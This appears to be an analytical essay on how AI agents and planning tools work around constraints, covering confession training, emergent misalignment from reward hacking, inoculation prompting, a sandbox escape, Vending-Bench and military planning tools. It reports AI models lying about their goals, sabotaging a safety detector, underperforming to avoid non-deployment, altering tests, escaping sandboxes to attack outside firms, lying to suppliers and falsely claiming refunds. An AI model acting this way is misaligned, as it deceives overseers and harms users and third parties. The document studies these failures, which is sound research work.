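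In tests that OpenAI designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained in this way broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions, so the share of its bad behaviour that it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. If it had misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, for example, that share would be 22 percent, compared with 5.5 percent if it had misbehaved in 80 percent.

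According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either over ambiguous instructions or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. A confession would not have corrected the Replit agent's claim about the lost database if the model had the facts wrong. Barak and colleagues also found that confessions got worse after training in one test, where a model that scored too well would not be deployed. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit. They add that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about, which a chain of thought might reveal.

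A confession also does not prevent the workaround. OpenAI found that models admitted in the confession to things they had hidden in the main answer, so the confession helps users only if the product requests it and shows it to them. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used little data and computing power by its own standards.

### What else a model learns when it cheats

Confessions leave the reward for cheating in place, so it matters what else a model learns from that reward. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. They first taught a model several ways to cheat on programming tasks, either by training it on invented documents that described the hacks or by describing them in its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in some of the programming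 environments from Claude's real training, which they chose because the hacks worked there.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways they had not trained or told it to, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how the model responded when asked about its goals. It wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, decided not to reveal this, and wrote what it called a plausible lie about wanting to help people. In half of its responses to simple questions like this, its reasoning showed it pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour.

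Anthropic tried ordinary safety training based on human feedback, but it only partly worked. The model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved on programming tasks, so a developer who tested it mainly by chatting would have thought the problem was solved.

A much simpler change, called inoculation prompting, worked better. The researchers added a line to the training instructions that began "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and explained that this would help them understand their environments. The model cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell to the level of a model that had never learned to cheat. A milder line, which said only that the task was to make the grading program pass, was just as effective and did not encourage extra cheating. Strict warnings against hacking made the other misbehaviour much worse.

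Anthropic hypothesizes that the instructions change what the cheating means. A model that cheats after a warning is also disobeying its developers, and the reward strengthens both habits. If the instructions permit the hack, the model is doing what it was told. Anthropic compares this to the party game Mafia, in which lying to friends is little evidence of how honest a person is outside the game. This hypothesis fits the results, including the harm done by strict warnings. Anthropic already uses the technique in training Claude, as a backstop for hacks that its other measures miss.

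Developers remove the permission when training ends, so the method depends on the model behaving differently without it. Khalifa and colleagues tested this with their arithmetic puzzle by adding a sentence to the instructions during training and deleting it afterwards. Two Qwen models cheated almost every time with the sentence and almost never without it. This result is better than Anthropic's in one respect, because the cheating itself nearly disappeared.

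It also shows that the models could still cheat and did so when the wording called for it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises this concern, stating in its full title that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment "behind contextual triggers". An impatient programmer might tell an agent to "just make the tests pass", which is quite close to Anthropic's milder line. Evaluations that never include such wording could miss the behaviour.

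How well inoculation works also depends on the details of the method. Anthropic found that more passes through the same training data weakened the effect in some cases. *Shallow Beliefs* tried to inoculate models by training them on synthetic documents instead of adding a line to the prompt, and found that this did not protect them.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Outsiders can't retrain Claude, so researchers at AISI rebuilt the experiment with openly available models and programming tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that the models learned to cheat fairly reliably but became misaligned only sometimes. Some barely changed. One of the worst, a small model called Olmo 7B, gave misaligned responses 12.8 percent of the time on average across the tests. Most of this came from a single test of whether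 it would frame a colleague, in which it gave misaligned responses 65 percent of the time.

In two of their four models, training on documents about hacking increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen. Some of the spread could therefore come from what the documents taught the models about cheating, rather than from rewarding them for it.

Golechha and colleagues later trained Olmo 7B with six different instructions about hacking, and it learned to cheat under all six. On two of the tests, the model showed the most misalignment when trained with inoculation prompts, the reverse of what Anthropic found. The researchers did only one run per instruction, and they used a setting that kept the model close to its starting point, which may have limited misalignment in all six runs. I would treat the result as a failure to confirm Anthropic's finding,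 not as evidence that inoculation does harm.

In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b without the documents. They used a varied set of programming environments with loopholes and let the models find the hacks themselves. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, but neither became more misaligned on Anthropic's tests. Telling the models during training that hacking was a sign of a broken, dangerous model did not produce misalignment either. Cheating fell briefly and then rose again, and the models never mentioned the warning in their reasoning.

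Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the documents may lead a model to see reward hacking as a single trait that goes with a malicious character. They also acknowledge their own training may have been too weak or too narrow. A commenter on their post says several earlier attempts to produce broad misalignment through reinforcement learning failed and were never published. If that is right, the published studies make the effect look more common than it is.

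In the largest experiment, reported by Anthropic in August 2026 in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. In simulations of recent security incidents, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside companies to steal an answer key, sometimes after noting that the target was real. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model still seemed well behaved wherever there was no clear grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sign that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself.

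Cheating in training can lead to many other kinds of misbehavior, but which kinds seems to vary. The 2025 model lied about its goals and undermined safety work, whereas the 2026 model did harmful things to get a high score. The second pattern may be more relevant to people using agents, since it fits how agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking a plausible risk factor in such incidents, and a simulation can't establish much more than that. They also say hacking is very hard to eliminate from large training runs, and recommend inoculation alongside better environments and monitoring.

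### Asking first

Some remedies take effect only while the agent is in use. ImpossibleBench and later tests found that agents cheat much less when their instructions tell them how to handle a conflict, or when they can stop and ask for help. But nobody can write an instruction for every obstacle, so an agent also needs a way to decide when to ask.

A simple rule compares the risk of going ahead with the cost of a question. Let p be the probability that the user, or anyone else the action affects, would object to the route. Let H be the harm if they do, and c the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

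p × H > c.

If an unwelcome action would take 100 minutes to fix and a question takes two minutes of the user's time, the agent should ask whenever the user is more than 2 percent likely to object. If the fix would take 1,000 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.2 percent.

This means a lot of questions. Imagine an agent that considers 1,000 doubtful routes in a month. For 700 of them the chance of an objection is 0.5 percent, for 200 it is 3 percent, for 80 it is 10 percent, and for the last 20 it is 50 percent. If asking always prevents the unwelcome action, the costs work out as follows:

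| When the agent asks | Questions | Unwelcome actions | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 27.5 | 2,750 |
| Above 20% | 20 | 17.5 | 1,790 |
| Above 2% | 300 | 3.5 | 950 |
| Always | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

The 2 percent rule produces the smallest total loss, but it interrupts the user 300 times and takes up ten hours. The user will approve about 276 of those requests, and people who have approved dozens of harmless requests tend to stop reading them carefully. If the user catches only half of the unwelcome actions, each question prevents half as much harm, so the threshold should double to 4 percent. An agent can interrupt less often by putting several questions in one message, as long as it can do other work in the meantime.

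The weakest part of the rule is the agent's estimate of p. The gym agent treated cancelling a stranger's place as a test, so it might well have put the chance of an objection near zero. Whatever the agent estimates, users should require approval for some kinds of action, such as those that it can't undo or that affect other people's property. The rule also applies only to routes that nobody has ruled out. If the user has forbidden a route, the agent shouldn't take it, even if it estimates that the harm would be low.

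### Fixing the failures that people find

OpenAI paused access to its long-running model after the model got out of a sandbox to post results on GitHub, and then combined several of these remedies. It turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better, added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, and gave users a clearer view of long runs. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

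Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour. But he argued that the new safeguards mostly catch the model when it tries to put the task ahead of its instructions, and leave it as willing as before to try. He doubted that forgetting the rule explained the model's escape attempt. In his view, trying a model out in stages can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem. He warned that if they only patch the latest symptom, they are "sitting on a time bomb", because a more capable model will find the nearest strategy they haven't blocked.

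OpenAI's report supports the staged approach. The model had already gone through the company's existing tests, and OpenAI discovered the new kinds of failure only because it let a limited group use the model under supervision. It then built tests from those incidents.

The two positions are compatible. Limited use is a good way to discover failures, but the replay can't show whether OpenAI removed their cause, because it used incidents the company already knew about and measured how many bad actions the safeguards caught. To answer Mowshowitz, OpenAI would have to show that the model attempts fewer such actions in unfamiliar situations, including ones where no monitor would stop it. Until then, his claim that the tendency remains is plausible but unproven, since better memory for instructions may have reduced the attempts somewhat.

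OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, suggests that the tendency is hard to train away. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than the previous model on two safety evaluations. OpenAI has not publicly identified the evaluations, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was.

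The model had also improved by becoming less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. But it was more likely to carry on without asking permission, sometimes by using outside tools when this could be unsafe. Judged by the rule for asking first, it was getting more work done partly by asking too seldom. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

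This time OpenAI found the problem before release, which counts in favour of its testing. The case also shows that a newer model can be worse in the respects the company has been trying to improve. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model, look for the cause of the problems, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. To reward accurate reports, its graders will have to compare what the model says it did with the log of what it did.

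## How workarounds enter plans made with decision-support tools

A decision-support tool only gives a person forecasts, options or draft plans, and the person makes the decision. If the tool works around an obstacle, the workaround is in the plan itself, and people may carry it out without knowing it is there. Comparing a report with a log would not reveal the workaround, because the tool has not taken any action.

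### Parcels, ammunition and courses of action

FedEx, UPS and Amazon use scheduling software to assign parcels to vehicles and to rework the schedule when an urgent parcel arrives. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes similar tools to help the US military resupply artillery units with ammunition and draw up the daily schedule of air missions. The air schedule currently takes 72 hours to prepare, because planners must match aircraft with crews, weapons and refuelling tankers, and one late change forces many others. With suitable software, the allocation might take minutes, followed by a few hours of human review. These tools do not exist yet, though parts of them may be in development.

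Another military use is drafting and comparing courses of action, which are alternative plans for the same mission. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) describes COA-GPT, an experimental system at the US Army's research laboratory. The commander's staff give it mission information as text and images, and a language model supplied with military doctrine proposes a course of action. The staff comment on the draft and the model revises it. Once the staff approve a draft, the software simulates it and scores the result, but the commander still chooses which course of action to use. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, writes that a human staff usually has time to compare two or three courses of action, while COA-GPT could produce dozens.

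In COA-GPT, a language model writes the plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would instead leave the allocation to conventional scheduling software and give language models narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of a document that partner countries are allowed to read.

### From a request to a plan

Suppose a hospital ward manager types, "Give me the cheapest roster for next month that covers every shift and respects everyone's rest." A language model or a programmer turns this into an objective (minimise cost) and a set of constraints, such as how many nurses each shift needs and the 11 hours off each nurse needs between shifts. An optimiser, a program that searches for the plan with the best score, then produces a roster. Finally, a person or a program writes the summary that the manager reads.

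A roster may never break a hard constraint, so the optimiser discards any that does. A roster may break a soft constraint at a stated penalty, which the optimiser adds to the roster's cost. The manager doesn't say in her request which kind she wants, although she probably thinks of the rest rule as hard.

| Stage | What can happen to a constraint | Example on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The manager leaves it out because it seems obvious | Two newly qualified nurses should not run a night shift alone |
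| Formal version | The programmer softens it | The 11-hour rule becomes a penalty of £200 |
| Formal version | The programmer redefines it | "Rest" includes nights on call at home |
| Data | The database lacks the information it needs | Nobody has recorded which nurses may give chemotherapy |
| Summary | The writer leaves out the breaches | "All shifts covered, under budget" |

Any of these is hard to spot at the next stage, because a formula looks just as complete when nobody entered one of the constraints.

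The data stage is easy to overlook because the formal version may be correct. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a mission that requires a weapon only specially qualified pilots may use. A squadron has two suitable aircraft and two available pilots, but the planning tool lacks the pilots' qualifications, which are in the squadron's own records. If the software treats a blank entry as "qualified", the constraint disappears without anyone deciding to drop it. If it treats a blank as "unqualified", it may reject a squadron that could have flown the mission. The safest design would mark the qualifications as unknown and tell the planner whom to ask.

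Missing or inaccurate data can also weaken a constraint that everyone remembers. The Army's reports on ammunition stocks have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. A rule that every unit must keep a reserve of shells does little good if the software has the wrong count.

Human planners also lose track of constraints. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe commands that keep their target lists in separate spreadsheets and slides, which soon stop matching. If a building has moved to the no-strike list, a planner with yesterday's copy may still schedule an attack on it. A shared, current database would prevent that particular mistake, which is one of the better arguments for the tools they propose.

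### Ten broken rest rules

Suppose a ward can fill ten shifts on next month's roster only by hiring a temporary nurse for £300 a shift or by using one of its own nurses, who would then have too little rest. Its own nurses are on fixed salaries, so using one adds nothing to the bill. Whoever set up the software made the rest rule soft, with a penalty of £200.

For each shift, let t be 1 if the optimiser hires a temporary nurse and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be 1 if it breaks the rest rule. The optimiser minimises

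300t + 200b, where t + b = 1.

Breaking the rule scores 200 and hiring scores 300, so the optimiser breaks the rule in all ten cases.

| Roster | Spent on temporary nurses | Penalties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the rule ten times | £0 | £2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hire ten temporary nurses | £3,000 | £0 | 3,000 |

The penalties exist only inside the program, so nobody pays them. The budget therefore looks £3,000 lower, even though the program scores this roster only 1,000 points better than the lawful one.

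A penalty above £300 stops it, because hiring then has the lower score. At exactly £300 the two options tie and the choice is arbitrary. But the penalty has to exceed the price of the most expensive alternative. If a temporary nurse costs £450 on a bank holiday, a penalty of £350 protects rest on ordinary days but not on the holiday.

How the penalty scales with the missing rest also matters. With a flat £200 per breach, the optimiser scores nine hours of rest the same as four. A penalty of £40 for each missing hour would discourage the worst breaches, but giving a nurse four hours instead of 11 would still add only £280 to the score, which is less than a temporary nurse costs.

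The usual reason for making a rest rule soft is that a hard one can leave the program with no roster to offer. If the rule is hard and no temporary nurses are available, no roster satisfies every constraint, and the manager has no plan for Monday. With a soft rule and a very high penalty for breaking it, she gets a roster that breaks the rule only where there is no alternative. This works well for preferences, such as who would like Fridays off. For a legal limit, it is usually better for the software to report that no lawful roster exists, so that someone with the authority to close beds or borrow staff can decide what to do.

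The manager sees a summary that reads, "All shifts covered. Spending on temporary staff is £3,000 below forecast." Both sentences are true. She asked for a roster that respects everyone's rest, so she assumes the software has found a better arrangement within the rules, and she may promise the finance department the same saving next month. Then a nurse points out that one of her shifts ends at eleven at night and the next starts at seven in the morning.

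The manager will probably feel misled, and with good reason. The summary is false because it doesn't mention the ten breaches. But nobody may have intended to deceive her. The optimiser minimised the score it was given, and the person who chose £200 may have done so years ago, when a temporary shift cost less than that.

The omission is harder to excuse if a language model wrote the summary from output that listed all ten breaches. It would then resemble the case of the agent that never mentioned the thirty unread invoices, and we would want to know what the model's training had rewarded. In either case, two more sentences would fix the summary for the reader: "Ten shifts break the rest rule. Avoiding this would cost £3,000."

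### How well language models keep to constraints

The optimiser in the roster example followed the constraints exactly as written, but language models that write plans themselves have often failed to do so. TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark by Jian Xie and colleagues, tested whether models could plan a trip of several days within a budget while meeting the traveller's wishes about rooms, food and transport, and some commonsense requirements, such as not repeating a restaurant. GPT-4 met all the requirements in only 0.6 percent of cases.

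That figure is now out of date, and later work showed that much of the difficulty was in the search. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2025), Yilun Hao and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded on 10 percent of TravelPlanner requests when it was given all the necessary information and wrote the plans itself. They then had a language model translate each request into formal constraints for a conventional solver, which raised the success rate to 93.9 percent.

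This is a strong argument for separating translation from search, but it doesn't show that translation is solved. TravelPlanner uses the same few kinds of constraint throughout, and the researchers could show the model how to write them. A ward's rules are less uniform, and the manager hasn't written some of them down.

People also change their requests while planning. Juhyun Oh, Eunsu Kim and Alice Oh tested how models handle this in *Flex-TravelPlanner* (2025) by adding requirements over several turns of a conversation and giving some a higher priority than others. The models often favoured a new preference over an older, more important constraint. For example, if a user set a firm budget and later mentioned that a sea view would be nice, the model might exceed the budget to provide the view. It would then be treating a hard constraint as a soft one, even though nobody had stated a penalty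 for breaking it.

In January 2026 the Qwen team published *DeepPlanning*, a benchmark that tests models on planning multi-day trips and on shopping tasks. Its constraints include overall limits on time and money, so a plan can be sensible at each step and still fail as a whole. The leading models at the time struggled with it, but companies have since released several stronger ones.

Test results for models that translate problems into formal optimisation can be misleading, because many tests check only whether the model's version has the same best score as the correct one. Suppose a model leaves out the rule about nurses' rest in a week when there are plenty of nurses. The best roster costs the same with or without the rule, so the model gets full marks, and the omission doesn't matter until the first busy week. The answer keys can be wrong too. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets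 LLMs* (Ziyang Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports high error rates in most of the standard problem collections.

*AutoVend* (2026), the newest relevant paper, gave five language-model agents a network of vending machines to manage. Stock in the shared warehouse earns nothing until someone takes it to a machine, and each trip costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple rule-based stock-control program. This result, which is mainly about the quality of plans, is a reason to compare an AI system's plan with a conventional one, but it doesn't show how often the agents broke rules.

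These benchmarks show that a fluent plan can break a requirement the user stated plainly, and that the risk depends heavily on whether a solver or the language model searches for the plan. None of them measures how often current models drop constraints in ordinary office planning.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A plan can also disappoint when it keeps every constraint and every estimate was made honestly. *The Optimizer's Curse*, a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, explains why.

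Suppose ten plans would each save £5 million. The planner doesn't know this and has only an estimate for each. The errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £1 million, so each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate. Because the plans are equally good, this is the one with the most favourable error. On average, its estimate is about £6.54 million, which is £1.54 million too high.

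The planner escapes being disappointed only if all ten errors are negative, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The overestimate grows with the number of plans:

| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | £0 |
| 2 | £0.56 million |
| 3 | £0.85 million |
| 10 | £1.54 million |
| 30 | £2.04 million |
| 100 | £2.51 million |

This matters for AI tools because they make it easy to generate options. A staff that used to compare three courses of action and now compares thirty should expect the winning plan's score to be much more inflated, even if the software estimates each plan as accurately as the staff did.

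Generating more options can still be worthwhile, because plans differ in quality. Suppose their true values also vary with a standard deviation of £1 million. On average, the best-looking of three plans is £0.60 million better than a typical plan, and its estimate is £0.60 million too high. With thirty plans, both the gain and the overestimate rise to £1.44 million.

The result also depends on the errors being independent. If all ten plans assume the same wrong price for fuel, that mistake raises or lowers every estimate together and doesn't affect which plan has the highest one. The mistake remains in the chosen plan's estimate, but choosing the highest estimate doesn't make it worse. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overestimate for ten equally good plans falls from £1.54 million to about £1.09 million.

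Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it. If τ is the standard deviation of the plans' true values and σ that of the errors, the adjusted figure is

average + (estimate − average) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

When τ and σ are equal, the planner halves each estimate's distance from the average. If plans of a certain kind save £5 million on average, an estimate of £8 million for one of them becomes £6.5 million. The expected shortfall of £1.5 million is an example of the "regressional" form of Goodhart's law. Few offices know τ or σ, but records of past estimates and results would give them a rough idea.

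Errors in estimates can also cause a plan to exceed a limit. Suppose drivers may spend no more than nine hours on the road. The cheapest set of routes will often use all nine hours, because unused time costs money. If the estimated times are as likely to be too low as too high, about half of those routes will run over. A manager who sees this may suspect that the software ignored the limit, even though the estimated time for every route was within it.

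So a result that falls short of the estimate is, alone, poor evidence that a tool has cheated. A check of the nurses' roster could have found its ten breaches before anyone worked a shift. The optimiser's curse isn't visible in the plan, and people can detect it only by comparing many estimates with what happened.

### The body count

American planners in the Vietnam War judged progress by the number of enemy dead, a measure that failed even though no AI was involved. Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, had brought quantitative management methods with him from Ford. Holding towns or territory meant little in that war, so the body count came to seem the best available sign of progress.

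Gallitelli describes two problems with the body count. Units exaggerated enemy casualties and played down their own to please their superiors, and even an accurate count would not have measured how determined the Viet Cong were to go on fighting. Better inspection might have reduced the false reporting, but the count would still have been a poor proxy. In Douglas Kinnard's later study of the war, only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure of success.

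Gallitelli also retells a joke from the period, which he calls apocryphal. In 1967 some Pentagon officials fed a computer every number they could find and asked when they would win in Vietnam. It answered that they had won in 1965.

He thinks COA-GPT could repeat the mistake. It scores a simulated plan partly by counting casualties on each side. It also calculates a total that adds 10 points for destroying an enemy force or seizing important ground and subtracts 10 for each friendly unit that is lost or retreats. On this scale, a plan that destroys four enemy units and loses one of its own gets 30 points. A plan that seizes one crossing and forces the enemy to withdraw gets 10, although many commanders would prefer it. The score leaves out harm to civilians and what the population will think afterwards, even if the commander cares about them.

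Gallitelli argues from history and from the scoring rules, and he doesn't test whether COA-GPT recommends worse plans. He also thinks such systems have real advantages in speed and in the range of options. Nobody has a motive to inflate the casualty count in a simulation, but inflated counts could return if a working version relied on reports from units that knew how their superiors would use them.

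### A year of selling snacks

The roster software and COA-GPT give their plans to a person, but in Vending-Bench a language model both makes the plan and carries it out. The original version, Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), has an agent run a simulated vending machine business. The agent can search for products, email suppliers and check its stock and bank balance, while a second agent fills the machine and collects the cash.

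Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version. The agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or change the terms, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The agent is told that profit is its primary goal and that it will be "judged solely" on its final bank balance. The objective has few stated limits, although a human manager given the same objective would normally assume that fraud was out of bounds.

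Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) found that all three new models lied to suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. In another, after its supplier refused to give it a discount, it told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the competitor matched them.

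Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. This test is sensible and fairly close to the traditional definition of lying.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
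| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined or proposed price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

The most profitable model was the honest one, so a high score did not require lying. We also cannot tell from the table how much the lies earned. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped colluding and made less money than Claude Opus 5, but the gap is smaller than the margin on the older model's average, which is about $2,100 either way.

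Customers also fared badly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds in the competitive version of the test. The model also recognised that fixing prices could break US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, told a customer it had processed a refund when it had not. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes what appears to be the same customer, who had bought an expired Snickers bar.

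The scoring makes this conduct unsurprising. A refund lowers the balance immediately, while the customer's goodwill might bring in more sales later, which count only if they arrive before the year ends. A real owner would still have to deal with the customers and suppliers after that, and perhaps with a lawsuit. The owner would also struggle to notice the problem in time, because a year of business produces 3,000 to 6,000 messages and the bank balance looks healthy.

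These results call for caution because no real supplier lost money, and a model may behave differently if it thinks it is playing a game. Some bluffing about rival offers is also common in human bargaining, and the simulated suppliers don't always bargain fairly either. The false refund is harder to excuse, since the customer wasn't bargaining. The experiment is good evidence that several current models will mislead third parties when their instructions stress profit, but we can infer little from it about how often they would do so if the instructions also mentioned honesty.

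### What "Off Target" documents and what it infers

*Off Target*, published in March 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines what such findings mean for military and intelligence work. It argues that AI systems have so far been kept from consequential jobs mainly by their limited abilities. As those abilities improve, it predicts that the main limit will be whether people can trust the systems to pursue the intended objective.

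The paper separates this problem, which it calls misalignment, from ordinary unreliability. As systems become more capable, they tend to make fewer ordinary mistakes, but a system that has learned the wrong objective may get better at pursuing it. It may also pass every test if the wrong objective happens to produce the same behaviour as the right one in those tests. The nurses' roster is an easy case by comparison, because anyone who opens the settings can read the £200 penalty, whereas nobody can look up an objective that a language model learned in training.

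CNAS's evidence comes from published research on commercial models and other AI systems. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use, and in some, the model's claims to the user contradicted its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes altered tests to make its code look successful, even when told not to.

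The paper also reports that Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test in more than 80 percent of cases in some evaluations, compared with under 10 percent for the previous model. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often. This matters for military planning because an army would normally try out a tool in exercises first. If a model can tell an exercise from an operation, good conduct in the exercise is weaker evidence than it seems of how the model will behave in the operation.

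From this evidence CNAS infers that misalignment may be more likely in national security work than elsewhere. It gives several reasons:

- War produces situations unlike those in training, and an adversary will try to create more of them.
- Developers train models to be honest and harmless, while military work sometimes calls for secrecy, deception and force, so the usual training may not carry over well.
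- Stories about military AI turning on its operators are common in the text that models learn from, and there is some evidence that such stories influence behaviour.

The first reason seems the strongest, because proxies often fail in unfamiliar conditions. The second is plausible, but training a model in when deception is authorised could instead make it more careful about when it isn't. The third relies on evidence about fiction in general, and nobody has shown that it affects a planning tool at an air base.

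The paper's planning examples are also hypothetical. It suggests that a system trained for tactical success might neglect the risk of escalation, and that a misaligned logistics program might repeat one weakness in every plan it made. It reports no case of either. CNAS states its main inference cautiously and acknowledges that there has been "only limited research" on whether a military setting makes models more likely to misbehave.

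Researchers could start to fill that gap without secret data. They could give a model the same scheduling problem several hundred times, with identical constraints and an impossible deadline, describing the task sometimes as parcels and vans and sometimes as ammunition and trucks. If the model broke or omitted more constraints in the military version, that would support CNAS's inference for this kind of task.

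## How far planners can trust these tools, and how they can check them

Planners have to decide how much to rely on a tool without waiting for that experiment. A ward manager who accepts every roster will sooner or later break a rule she meant to keep, but she gains nothing from the software if she rebuilds every roster by hand.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people work with machines, defines trust as an attitude. Someone who trusts a machine or a colleague expects it or them to help reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and there is something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a plan without recalculating it. The two usually go together, but a planner may trust a tool and not use it because setting it up takes longer than doing the job, or distrust it and use it anyway because the plan is due in ten minutes.

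Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. A manager might reasonably trust her software to cover every shift but still check the nurses' rest, because she knows that somebody chose the penalty for breaking the rest rule. If she had only one level of trust in the software, she would check both or neither.

Lee and See give examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

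Researchers call over-reliance "automation bias" and premature distrust "algorithm aversion". *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no warning. A hidden workaround can cause both at once. The ward manager accepted a bad roster because nothing in the summary warned her that it broke the rest rules.

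Distrusting a tool can do as much damage as trusting it too much. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

A tool with a good record still carries risk. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A planner who has accepted fifty good plans will probably read the next one less carefully.

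### Why a hidden workaround costs more trust than an error

If a tool underestimates fuel use by 10 percent, the planner can add a margin next time and keep using it. But a margin won't help if she discovers that the tool exceeded a limit and left this out of the summary, because she doesn't know what else is missing.

People also treat one dishonest act as stronger evidence of dishonesty than one poor performance is of incompetence. We accept that competent people have bad days, but we assume that an honest person would not cheat even when they could gain by it. People therefore still think of someone who embezzled once as an embezzler, even after many honest years.

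In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) used this difference to predict how people would respond to apologies and denials. In their first experiment, 200 students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched an interview in which a recruiter confronted the applicant with an accusation from her last job that she had understated a client's income on a tax return. Some students heard that she hadn't known the rules, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised or denied it.

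An apology generally worked better when the accusation concerned the applicant's knowledge, and a denial worked better when it concerned her honesty. The pattern held in a second experiment, in which 444 students also read an official ruling on whether she was guilty. Neither response appeared to restore trust fully. Admitting a breach of integrity did the applicant little good, which fits the idea that such a breach is harder to repair. But Kim and colleagues compared apologies with denials and did not test that idea directly.

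Among applicants found guilty of a deliberate breach, those who had lied about it were rated almost as highly on most measures as those who had confessed. If people respond to software in the same way, training a model on users' approval would reward it little more for admitting a hidden shortcut than for lying about it.

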